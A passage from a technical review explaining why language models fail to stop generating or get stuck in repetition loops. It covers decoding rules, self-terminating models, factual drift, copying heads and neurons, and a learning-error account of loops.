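
Suppose $s_t$ is always 0.001. The product is then $0.999^n$, which shrinks to zero, so the output ends with certainty. Its mean length is $1/0.001=1{,}000$ tokens.

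Now suppose that $s_t=1/t^2$ from step 2 on, with no chance of stopping at step 1. Each factor can be split:

$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right)=\prod_{t=2}^{n}\frac{(t-1)(t+1)}{t^2}=\frac{n+1}{2n}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches 1/2, so half of all outputs never end, even though the model could stop at any step after the first. The chance of stopping at each step falls too fast to guarantee that the output eventually ends.

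With a slower decline, such as $s_t=1/t$ from step 2 on, the share of outputs still unfinished after $n$ steps is $1/n$. Each output eventually ends with probability 1, but the mean length is infinite because very long outputs are too common.

| Tokens written | Still writing, $s_t=0.001$ | Still writing, $s_t=1/t$ | Still writing, $s_t=1/t^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
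| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 50.005% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 50% |

With a cap of 100 tokens, the constant stopping probability looks worst of the three, although all of its outputs would eventually end without the cap.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule. Output is certain to end if and only if $s_t$ equals 1 at some step or the sum of all the $s_t$ is infinite. Counting from step 2, the sum is infinite if $s_t$ is always $0.001$ or equals $1/t$. If $s_t$ equals $1/t^2$, the sum is only about 0.645, so the output might never end.

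Du and colleagues also proved that text generated by transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, always ends under plain sampling, which draws from the full distribution. A transformer with a fixed number of layers keeps its internal vectors within a bounded region however long the text becomes. The end token's probability therefore cannot fall below some positive minimum, and the $1/t^2$ case cannot arise. But the proof sets no useful limit on length, because a minimum of one in a billion would satisfy it and still allow a mean length of a billion tokens.

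### How a decoding rule can remove the ending

The guarantee no longer holds when the decoding rule excludes some tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, call a model consistent if it gives infinite outputs a total probability of zero. They call a decoding rule incomplete if it considers only part of the vocabulary at each step. Greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling are all incomplete, and so is top-k sampling, which draws from the $k$ most probable tokens. If the rule excludes the end token at every step, the output never ends, even when the model is consistent.

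If the end token has a constant probability of 0.001, plain sampling ends after 1,000 tokens on average. But if the tokens ranked above the end token always have a combined probability of more than 95%, sampling with a top-p of 0.95 never selects it, so the output never ends. DeepSeek evaluated DeepSeek-R1 with a top-p of 0.95. Within a loop, this setting also makes sampling the same as greedy decoding whenever the next repeated token has a probability above 0.95, because that token is the only candidate.

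Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen by constructing a small network that always ranks the end token last. The proof shows only that such a model exists, so they also tested trained models. They trained recurrent networks, an older type of language model, on Wikipedia text and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. For the simpler of two designs, 12.35% of continuations reached that limit under greedy decoding, 0.06% under nucleus sampling with a very narrow top-p of 0.2, and none under plain sampling.

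The same measurement on the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 gave 37.91% under greedy decoding. The limit there was only 500 tokens, so the figure probably includes some outputs that would have ended later.

*TD-DPO* (2026) directly measured the end token's probability in models for conversations about autism therapy. The test placed a complete reference answer in the model's output, let the model continue greedily for 16 steps, and recorded the probability at each step. Models tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected answers gave the end token a consistently lower probability than models trained only on good examples. This test can reveal a weak stopping signal without running outputs to the cap.

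### Models built to stop

Welleck and colleagues proposed two remedies. The simpler one is to always include the end token in the set that top-k or nucleus sampling draws from. The output is then again guaranteed to end, but they noted that it can still get stuck repeating itself before it does.

Their other remedy changes the model. A self-terminating model calculates the end token's probability separately from the rest of the vocabulary and never lets it fall. A small constant $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly it must rise. After $t$ steps it is at least

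$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

Once the probability of the end token passes one half, no other token can score higher, so greedy decoding must stop. This happens within 693 steps with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and within 6,931 with $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Experiments on recurrent networks fit these limits: no continuations reached 1,500 tokens with $\varepsilon=0.001$, but a few did with $\varepsilon=0.0001$. For GPT-2, Welleck and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.0025$, which forces an ending within 277 steps. The share of continuations still unfinished at 500 tokens fell from 37.91% to zero, but the model became worse at predicting text, and its perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

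A stopping probability that can only rise fits language poorly. Choi, Cho and Lee (2023), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, illustrate this with two sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl". After "boy", the model should give the end token a substantial probability, which should drop sharply if the sentence continues. Their version keeps a rising minimum but lets the probability move up and down above it. On a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the new version left no more unfinished outputs than the ordinary model or the original self-terminating model under any decoding rule they tried, and it predicted text better than the original self-terminating model. The ordinary GPT-2 finished all its outputs within 1,000 tokens with top-k sampling at $k$ = 2 or 4, so changing the decoding rule was enough in that case.

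No paper since mid-2024 appears to have applied either design to a current reasoning model or vision-language model. Both would also be hard to use for long reasoning. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the original design would let greedy decoding run for up to about 69,000 tokens. But under plain sampling the rising minimum applies at every step, so at least half of all outputs would end within about 370 tokens. An $\varepsilon$ small enough to permit 30,000 sampled tokens would let greedy decoding run for hundreds of millions of tokens. Operators of reasoning models can force an ending in other ways, such as inserting the marker that closes the chain of thought.

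### Correct facts first, wrong ones later

An output that ends on time can still lose its way. The 2024 study by Spataru and colleagues is an early measurement of this within single outputs, from before reasoning models were common. They had Llama 2, in its 70-billion-parameter version, write biographies of 500 people. A program then split each biography into single facts, about 44 on average, and checked them against an external source. Their score looks for the point that best divides correct facts from incorrect ones:

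$$\mathrm{SD}=\max_k\ \frac{1}{2}\Big(\text{share correct among the first }k+\text{share incorrect among the rest}\Big)$$

In one example, 88% of the facts before the best dividing point were correct and 78% of those after it were wrong, for a score of 0.83. The average score across all biographies was 0.78. Spataru and colleagues expected randomly ordered facts to score about 0.5, but that baseline is too low because the score always uses the most favourable split. Their comparison with randomly reordered facts is better evidence. By that test, more than 40% of the biographies had a statistically significant separation.

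The dividing point often came early, falling within the first tenth of the facts in 37% of biographies. Fewer than 7% contained ten correct facts before the first error. The separation was about as strong in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as in GPT-4, although GPT-4 got more facts right overall. The models may have lost track as they wrote, or the later facts may have been harder, since a biography usually opens with the best-known facts and moves on to obscure ones that a model is less likely to know. Asking for the same facts in a different order would help distinguish these explanations.

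Spataru and colleagues improved accuracy by ending each biography as soon as the end token entered the five most probable tokens. The share of correct facts rose from 45% to 58%, but the average number of facts fell from 44 to 14. Without this rule, the model often kept writing after the end token had ranked fairly high.

### Rumination and lost answers in long reasoning

Reasoning models can also lose a correct answer after finding it. Marjanović and colleagues divided DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought into an opening attempt and later rounds of reconsideration, using GPT-4o to label 400 chains from four kinds of task. They use the term "rumination" for returning to an approach already examined. The term covers both the robe problem, where the rechecking was harmless, and the seating problem, where the model's later reasoning cast doubt on a correct result. The researchers sampled each chain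 as a single output at temperature 0.6 and set no cap on its length.

On harder mathematics problems, the model repeated sequences of five words or tokens more often and used a less varied vocabulary. Both are measures of rumination, but they depend on the length of the text. Marjanović and colleagues divided vocabulary diversity by the logarithm of length, which may not remove that effect. Harder problems may therefore appear to cause more rumination partly because the reasoning chains are longer. The measures also track wording, although rumination is defined in terms of ideas. The seating example is stronger evidence that the model went back to old approaches, but it is one case.

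*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks which final answer is most probable at successive points in a chain of thought. It identifies cases in which the correct answer is the most probable for a time and then loses that position as reasoning continues, though it sometimes recovers later. The method can detect harmful drift that never repeats a phrase and distinguish it from a long detour that ends in the correct answer. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes both outcomes in selected examples, which cannot show how common either is. In five problems, a model kept checking after it had the solution and remained correct, while in others prolonged exploration ended in a wrong answer.

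Many failures may start too early to be called drift. *AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight language models on abduction, the task of finding the best explanation for a set of observations. Reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer contained more unresolved contradictions than correct ones from the first steps, before the model had settled on any explanation. Around the middle, they also contained more backtracking and uncertainty. Backtracking was thus associated with failure more than with recovery, but the comparison does not show that it causes errors, because models may backtrack more on harder items.

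*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual CAPTCHAs and examined whether later reasoning corrected a wrong first reading of the puzzle. Models switched to the correct reading in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. In 19.8% of failed attempts, the model had worked out the correct solution or most of it. Of 36 attempts in which the model worked out the solution but rejected it, 86% contained a made-up observation. In this pattern, the model returns to an old claim and also drifts away from the image. An attempt can span several actions and screens, so these figures do not measure what happens within one uninterrupted output.

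### Traps near the right answer

In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation for why reasoning slows down on hard problems. They studied small models that reason without writing, by repeatedly applying the same calculation to a set of numbers, called the latent state, until the answer it encodes stops changing. The tasks included Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles.

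For each problem, they kept the model fixed, varied only the starting numbers, and counted how many rounds the answer took to settle. On hard problems, runs with nearly identical starting numbers could take very different numbers of rounds. A map of those counts had a fractal pattern, with fine detail at every scale in some models. The slow runs lingered near almost-correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze path that led to a dead end.

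These points work like a mountain pass. A ball rolling up towards the pass slows near the top, then rolls down one side or the other depending on tiny differences in its path. To find out where these points come from, Lai and colleagues trained another small model to solve systems of eight equations with eight unknowns. Early in training, the model stayed at a wrong answer once it reached one. About 150,000 steps into training, it began to solve the problems. It then lingered at wrong answers before moving on, so learning to escape them made some runs longer.

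The results concern delay within a single run, and in most of the analysed cases the model eventually settled. Lai and colleagues excluded groups of starting points if fewer than 90% reached the model's final answer or if more than 1% were still changing at the limit, which removes most of the cases that would resemble non-termination. They nevertheless present the finding as a general property of modern reasoning models. One important difference is that a written chain of thought keeps every earlier step in the input, while a latent state is overwritten each round. DeepSeek-R1's repeated returns to a wrong count look similar, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism produces them.

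### Repairs that undo each other

In their bug-fixing experiment, Wang-Lin and colleagues had a model repeatedly review 40 submitted programs for each of 20 programming-contest problems. On each call, the model either rewrote the whole file or made one small edit, and hidden tests then determined whether the program worked. The repair rate is the chance that a call fixes a broken program, and the damage rate is the chance that it breaks a working one. The table gives both rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite under greedy decoding.

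| Method | Program at the start | Repair rate per call | Damage rate per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | Working | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| One edit | Broken | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Whole file | Working | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Whole file | Broken | 10.1% | 7.3% |

With single edits, damage was far more common than repair. If the rates in the first row stayed constant, the share of working programs would eventually settle at $6.2/(6.2+29.3)$, or about 17%. Whole-file rewriting did better, and for programs that started out broken, it repaired more often than it damaged. But at temperature 0.7, damage exceeded repair in all of these settings, though only slightly for whole-file rewriting of broken programs.

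Single edits also led to more and longer cycles. Some cycles alternated between a working and a broken program, so the result depended on when the calls stopped. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, while a model making a single edit has to compensate for that edit in the next call. Both models they tested are fairly weak by late-2026 standards, and neither saw test results or the history of its edits. Many coding agents see both, so the rates are more a warning about repeated editing without that information than an estimate for such agents.

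Some individual responses also looped. In one, Gemini filled the program with copies of a comment about how the original code calculated a count. Those copies were in the model's context as it wrote the next one, but the edits it had made in earlier calls never were. Repeated text in the context may therefore help explain the looping comment, but it cannot explain the cycle of edits.

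## Why a loop continues once it has begun

The best-measured explanation of why loops last is self-reinforcement, in which each repetition of a passage makes the model more likely to repeat it again. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, so each copy raises the probability of another. Under greedy decoding, the model writes the next copy whenever every token in it scores higher than the alternatives.

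The first step describes how language models generate text, and the third follows from the definition of greedy decoding. Only the second is an empirical claim, and it isn't strictly necessary for a loop under greedy decoding, which continues the copy as long as its tokens already rank first, even if their probabilities never rise.

The rise in probability matters more when the model samples its tokens. If each token in a 12-token sentence has the same probability of matching the previous copy, the chance of another complete copy is that probability to the twelfth power.

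| Probability of each token | Chance of another full copy | Further copies on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 8 |
| 0.999 | 98.8% | 83 |

When each repeated token has a probability of 0.9, plain sampling leaves the loop almost at once. At 0.999, it stays in the loop for about 83 more copies, or 1,000 tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, sampling would never leave the loop in either of the last two rows. Self-reinforcement can therefore turn a repetition that sampling would easily break into one that it rarely breaks.

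### Sentences repeated a hundred times

Holtzman and colleagues noticed this feedback in examples from GPT-2. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured it systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens from the vocabulary. They repeated each one 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for instance, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first.

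A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three sets. The probabilities rose with almost every further copy until they levelled off. The share of tokens that both gained probability and ranked first, which is the share that matters for greedy decoding, rose in the same way. The random strings showed the effect too, so it does not depend on the passage making sense.

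Sentences that were initially more probable gained probability faster with repetition and levelled off higher. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so a model's own output is especially prone to repetition. This may partly explain why sampling helps. Sampled sentences are less probable on average, so the tendency to repeat them starts out weaker, and sampling also gives the model a chance to leave the loop before that tendency grows.

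Since the researchers controlled the number of copies and kept the sentence fixed, the experiment shows that the copies caused the rise, but it provides less evidence about why. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, and such repeats make up only 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia training set. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words earlier. They leave open whether the deeper cause lies in the network's architecture, its internal representations or language itself.

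They also tried to remove the effect with DITTO, a method that trains the model on artificially repeated sentences to halve each token's probability with every copy. After training, the probabilities fell as the copies accumulated. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences in the model's output dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%, and its predictions of ordinary text improved slightly. The result fits the idea that self-reinforcement sustains loops. But DITTO also penalises the first repeat, so it may work partly by preventing loops from starting.

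Unlikelihood training, a rival method in the same study, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained this way, the probabilities still rose. Yet with one version of the method, only 0.05% of the sentences in the model's own output were duplicates, although the text often had little to do with the prompt. Apparently, a model can keep the tendency to reinforce repetition and still seldom loop if it seldom produces the first repeat.

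### One looping example in a thousand

Human text contains few loops, but Pipis and colleagues showed that a model can learn to continue them from very few examples. They used their star-graph task, in which a small network learns to walk from a start node through a junction to a goal. At the junction, the training walks returned to the start 30% of the time. In a second version of the training data, one walk in a thousand only went back and forth between the start and the junction.

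The researchers then had each network produce 4,000 walks under greedy decoding and recorded the probability of going back at every visit to the junction. Without the looping examples, this probability stayed roughly flat, except in one variant of the task, where it drifted down. With the looping examples, it climbed towards 1 in most walks as the loop continued.

A short calculation explains how one example in a thousand can have this effect. In an ordinary walk, the step from the start to the junction has a probability of 0.7 and the step back 0.3, so a round trip has a probability of 0.21. In a looping walk it is certain. Each round trip therefore makes it nearly five times more likely, relative to the alternative, that the walk is one of the looping ones. At the $v$-th visit to the junction, the odds are

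$$\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{1}{0.7^{\,v}\times 0.3^{\,v-1}}.$$

An ideal predictor would combine the two possibilities in proportion to these odds:

| Visit to the junction | Chance that this is a looping walk | Probability of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 32% |
| 5 | 42% | 60% |
| 7 | 94% | 96% |

The examples are too rare to affect the first few visits, but after six round trips they are almost the only remaining explanation of the walk. On this account, self-reinforcement need not be a malfunction. A network trained on a few endlessly repeating documents is right to predict that a text which has repeated itself 20 times will do so again. The problem comes from using that prediction to generate the text. Pipis and colleagues suggest that such documents in the web text used for early training could have this effect on real models, but they did not test this on a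 real model.

The rising probability lengthened loops mainly when the decoding rule left some chance of escape. In the variant where the training walks never explored wrong branches, the average number of returns to the start at temperature 0.2 rose from 6 to 34, and the share of walks that reached the goal fell from 20% to 10%.

Two further experiments show what the effect depends on. In one, the network had to choose among five branches that initially looked equally good. A clear build-up required one looping example in a hundred. The average probability of the most-visited branch then rose from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth. Walks that reached the tenth visit had also started at 0.21, so the rise was not caused by loop-prone walks lasting longer. When the training walks instead favoured untried branches, the network never revisited a branch under greedy decoding, so there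 was no loop to amplify. Pipis and colleagues therefore call self-reinforcement a catalyst that strengthens a loop with another cause.

### The same build-up in a reasoning model

Real reasoning models show a similar rise in confidence. Pipis and colleagues plotted the probability of the top-ranked token through two failed AIME solutions by OpenThinker3-1.5B. The probability varied widely during the reasoning and moved towards 1 once the final loop had begun. These are only two traces, but they agree with the measurements on older models.

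The researchers also used one of the two to test how much the preceding text matters. The problem was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model made an error, ran into a contradiction, and repeated both several more times. It later got stuck checking which three digits add up to 17. The researchers cut the solution off at two points and had the model's teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it greedily, five times from each point.

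QwQ-32B found the error and reached the correct answer all five times when it continued from the first contradiction, but it looped all five times when it continued from the point where the final loop began. Because QwQ-32B rarely loops in its own solutions, a student model's confused text seems able to make a more reliable model loop. However, the second starting point comes after more repetition and also falls in the middle of a different calculation. Continuing from that point with the earlier repetitions removed would separate the effects of these two differences.

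Models sometimes leave a loop after it has begun, which is evidence against an irresistible pull. In the problem about two-letter words, QwQ-32B moved on after circling for several paragraphs. In the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B wrote the same line of sums several times, then proposed trying without the digit 8, and only later fell into the loop that lasted. Both models used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, so the small change that each copy makes to the input can be enough to end a loop.

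### Heads that copy

Researchers have run experiments on the network's internals to find the parts that do the copying. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads bring information from earlier positions into the current one, with weights that determine how much comes from each. The feed-forward network then processes the result, and its individual units are called neurons.

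Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern by looking up its previous occurrence. If a text contains "the ruthenium complexes" and, some lines later, "the ruthenium", an induction head attends to the token that came after the earlier "ruthenium" and raises the probability of "complexes". This keeps names consistent and helps a model learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Induction heads also continue loops in the same way, and each repetition adds another occurrence to copy from.

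Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested whether induction heads sustain repetition in Llama 3.1 8B. They fed the model random 50-token sequences, with each sequence repeated four times, and ranked its 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the matching place in earlier copies. Then, in 100 greedily decoded outputs that contained repetition, they switched off the top-ranked heads from the point where the repetition began.

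Switching off the top 3%, or 31 induction heads, sharply reduced the number of repetitive outputs. Switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced repetition somewhat, and switching off a larger share of the induction heads brought it back. Damage to a network can disrupt a loop without removing its cause, and heavier damage can produce new repetition. The sharp drop from so few heads still suggests that they contribute to repetition, but the experiment does not show that they are the only cause.

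The intervention also badly impaired the model's ability to learn from a prompt, which needs the same heads that help to sustain a loop. Doan and colleagues gave the model ten examples of letter sequences (such as XHXH and ZEWF) or word pairs, each labelled as following a pattern or not, and asked it to label another. Without the 31 heads, the share of patterned items it recognised fell by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task.

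### Neurons and features tied to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that become more active once repetition begins. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters and marked where the repeated passage appeared for the second time. They then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before that point with its average over the 30 after it. A small number of neurons became much more active, and in Gemma 2B the activation of the top ones kept growing as the repetition went on. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle of the network.

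Neurons that respond to repetition do not necessarily cause it, so the researchers tested the effect of lowering and raising their activation. In 100 new texts per model, they set the neurons to zero from the point where repetition began. This reduced the number of texts that repeated by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, more than switching off random neurons did. When they raised the neurons' activation in texts that had not repeated, repetition became common. In one example, Gemma 2B finished its sentence and then began to copy sentences it had written before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying more than they favour particular words.

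Raising the activation of random neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, though less than raising the repetition neurons did, which again suggests that many disturbances can end in a loop. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the repetition problem to the repetition neurons and ask what causes the other 70%. This split is only a rough guide, because 30% understates the neurons' normal role if other parts of the network can take over when they are off, and overstates it if switching them off also disturbs unrelated processes.

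Doan and colleagues later separated the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by depth. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones. It gives the loss in pattern recognition after ten examples and, for the neurons, when 250 of them are switched off.

| Switched off | Change in repetitive outputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3% of induction heads | Sharp drop | Pattern recognition down 53–77 points |
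| Repetition neurons in the last layers | Down by up to 40% | Pattern recognition down 38–68 points |
| Repetition neurons in the middle layers | Some reduction | Pattern recognition down 2–7 points |
| Repetition neurons in all layers (Hiraoka and Inui) | Down by up to 25–35% | Perplexity little changed |

The researchers propose that induction heads detect the repeated pattern and then activate the neurons that reproduce it. As evidence, they report that switching off the heads and neurons together lowered pattern recognition by more than 90 points in three of five tasks, a larger drop than from switching off either group alone. But they ran this joint test on the labelling tasks, not on repetitive outputs, so it remains unclear whether the two groups form a chain in an actual loop.

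A third approach uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment, in the hope that each stands for something a person can recognise. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, boosted features one at a time in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if boosting it produced text that scored at least 0.4 on a repetition scale from 0 to 1. They then boosted or switched off all the repetition features in a layer and compared the effect with boosting the same number of ordinary features.

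| Model and layer | Questions | Unchanged | Ordinary features boosted | Repetition features boosted | Repetition features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | Asking for lists | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | Simple factual | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | Asking for lists | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | Simple factual | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

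The researchers selected the features because boosting them increased repetition, which partly explains the effect of boosting. Switching the features off is a fairer test. This lowered the repetition score on list questions, where the models repeated themselves most, but made almost no difference on factual questions, where there was little repetition to remove. The score counts single words that occur more than once, so a lower score means more varied vocabulary but not necessarily fewer loops. Many of the features that turned up on more than one set of questions had a recognisable subject, such as names, times or mathematics. They may be ordinary features that lead to repetition when boosted too far, rather than dedicated parts of a copying mechanism.

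These interventions show that several parts of a transformer contribute to short repetitions and that no single part accounts for all of them. None of the interventions involved a reasoning model or an output of many thousands of tokens.

### Stages of a loop in long reasoning

Duan and colleagues tracked looping in two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, on their LoopBench tasks. They trace statement loops back to well before any sentence repeats.

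Researchers averaged the last layer's internal states over each sentence of a solution, then sorted the sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of those averages. In normal reasoning, the sequence of groups kept changing. Before a loop, it began to cycle through the same few groups while the sentences still differed in wording. Many of those sentences expressed doubt or introduced another attempt.

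Sentence openers such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe" became more frequent. The model's next-token probabilities are typically spread over many options at these words, so the continuation is uncertain. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping samples, both the density of these words and the share of attention they received peaked just before the repetition began.

Once the wording repeated, entropy, a measure of how widely the next-token probabilities are spread, fell sharply towards zero, and the top token's probability jumped. The researchers also compared the model's internal states at the same word in successive cycles, such as the "But" that opened a paragraph. The states grew more alike with every cycle until they were nearly identical.

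The models' attention was V-shaped, meaning that they attended mostly to the very first tokens and the most recent ones. Normal generation has this pattern too, but in a loop the recent tokens are copies, so the positions that receive most of the attention all favor the same continuation. Repeated text from further back also received a growing share of attention.

Numerical loops, by contrast, tended to arise in calculations whose correct result is repetitive. The repeated digits fill the recent context without any earlier period of uncertainty.

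### What a 99% accurate classifier can show

Duan and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to tell looping from normal states, and all of them reached 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy in both models. The researchers take this as evidence that a loop is a distinct internal condition, which is plausible. The signal is also useful for early warning, but it does not show what started the loop.

A state was labeled as looping if the text around it repeated. A program that searched for duplicate sentences would separate looping from non-looping states just as well, without identifying the cause of the loop. A classifier that reads the internal states could reach high accuracy from any difference between repeated and new text that affects those states, including differences that are only consequences of the repetition.

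We would also expect nearly identical states in every cycle, whatever started the loop, if the model attends mainly to recent text and that text keeps repeating. This similarity helps explain why loops last, since the model can leave one only if something changes from one cycle to the next. Repeated tokens also receive a growing share of attention, partly because they make up a growing share of the text.

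The surge of "Wait" and "But" comes before the loop, so it could be a cause. But a model that cannot solve a problem may both express more doubt and be more likely to loop, without the doubt causing the loop. One could test this by removing or inserting such words in a solution shortly before the loop and letting the model continue. Duan and colleagues compared samples but did not run this test.

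Their description of loops as "nearly inescapable" is also too strong as a general rule. OpenThinker3-1.5B escaped a loop under greedy decoding, and Eshra and colleagues found a model whose heavily repetitive responses mostly ended on their own.

### Where the first copies come from

Self-reinforcement requires some repetition to already be present. Xu and colleagues supplied the first copies by hand, and Hiraoka and Inui began their search for neurons at the second appearance of a passage. Both methods are suited to studying how repetition continues, but they leave out the moment it starts.

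In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let them continue greedily for up to 300 tokens. In 82% of cases the output fell into a cycle. For each cycle, the researchers built a second prompt that contained only the repeated passage, written out twice. The model then produced the same repeating text from both the natural prompt and the artificial one.

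In both settings, the probability of another copy rose with the number of copies already present, which confirms the older finding. The model's confidence was low at first after the artificial prompt and rose quickly, but after the natural prompt it was already high in the first cycle. Some of that early confidence comes from how the natural prompts were selected, since they were already known to produce loops.

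The researchers also estimated how much each attention head in the 1.4-billion-parameter model favoured the token that would continue the cycle. Two heads did so in both settings. With natural prompts, their contribution grew little at first, then jumped to its maximum at the second cycle, when the text contained two copies to match. Before that, many heads each favoured the repeated token slightly. The strong copying signal therefore seems to arrive after repetition has begun, while the first copies seem to come from small contributions across many heads. Because this evidence comes from reading the heads' outputs rather than switching heads off, it is better evidence for the order of events than for their causes.

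This order fits Duan and colleagues' observation that a reasoning model's uncertainty peaks before the loop and vanishes inside it. It also reconciles two accounts of repetition in the literature, one as a response to uncertainty and the other as a result of overconfidence. A model can be uncertain how to continue a solution, repeat a line when no continuation is clearly better, and then become confident only about the repetition.

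Self-reinforcement doesn't explain why the model makes that first restatement. Nearly every long solution repeats a sentence or returns to an earlier step at some point, and most still reach an answer. Self-reinforcement by itself also doesn't explain why looping differs between problems and models. Most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped more on harder problems, and student models looped more than their teacher. But a copied sentence gives the model the same pattern to repeat in an easy problem as in a hard one. The difference more likely comes from how much probability the model gives to a step that would move the solution forward.

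## Loops as errors in learning: hard steps, easy steps and repeated mistakes

Pipis and colleagues attribute many loops to errors in learning, which are systematic differences between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it learned. They observe that students loop far more often than their teachers, as OpenThinker3-1.5B does compared with QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher perfectly would give every next token the same probability as the teacher does, after any preceding text, so the two would loop equally often under the same decoding rule. The student must therefore have learned a different distribution.

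This shows only that the two models differ somewhere, which is expected when one has about 20 times as many parameters as the other. The student also learned from a finite set of the teacher's solutions rather than from the teacher's probabilities. If the developers had removed looping solutions from that set, a student that learned it perfectly would loop even less than the teacher. The explanation's account of which errors cause loops is more informative. Some steps are hard to learn, so a model gives them too little probability. Other errors are small but recur whenever the model returns to the same decision.

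### How a hard step loses to an easy one

Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training text usually continues with the next step of the argument but sometimes restates an earlier line. The restatement is easy to learn because the model only has to copy, while the next step is harder because it depends on details of the problem that the model may not be able to work out. Proposition 3.1 in the paper describes an extreme version of this.

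There are $n$ kinds of context, all equally common in the training text. In contexts of kind $i$, the text takes the hard step $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and the easy step $a_0$ with probability $p$. The learner cannot tell the kinds of context apart, so it has to use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. The proposition says that maximum-likelihood training then leads to

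$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

To prove this, write the average training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the steps in the text:

$$L=-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum under this constraint, a small increase in any of them must lower the loss at the same rate $\mu$, because otherwise moving probability from one step to another would lower it further. This gives

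$$\frac{p}{q_0}=\mu,\qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i}=\mu.$$

Hence $q_0=p/\mu$ and $q_i=(1-p)/(n\mu)$. These add up to $1/\mu$, so $\mu=1$, which gives the stated probabilities. The loss is strictly convex, so this is the only minimum.

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the training text moves forward 70% of the time. The learner divides that 70% among five candidates, giving each 0.14, and keeps 0.30 on the easy step. Greedy decoding on the training distribution would always move forward, but on the learned one it always takes the easy step. The choice flips once

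$$n>\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 2.33 in this example. With two candidates, each hard step has a probability of 0.35 and still ranks first. With three, each has 0.23 and the easy step wins. If the text restated itself only 5% of the time, the model would have to confuse at least 20 candidates before the choice flipped.

The learner gives the easy step exactly the right probability, and without more information no other set of probabilities would fit the training text better. The problem comes from choosing the most probable option. If the easy step returns the model to the same decision, it will have the same probabilities and make the same choice again. The table shows how often a learner with no memory of earlier visits would take the easy step at different temperatures, with $p=0.3$ and $n=5$.

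| Temperature | Learner that knows the right step | Learner that confuses five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 90% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature helps the first learner but makes the second get stuck. At a temperature of 1, both take the easy step equally often, though the second still picks the right hard step only 14% of the time.

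### A graph with one hard decision

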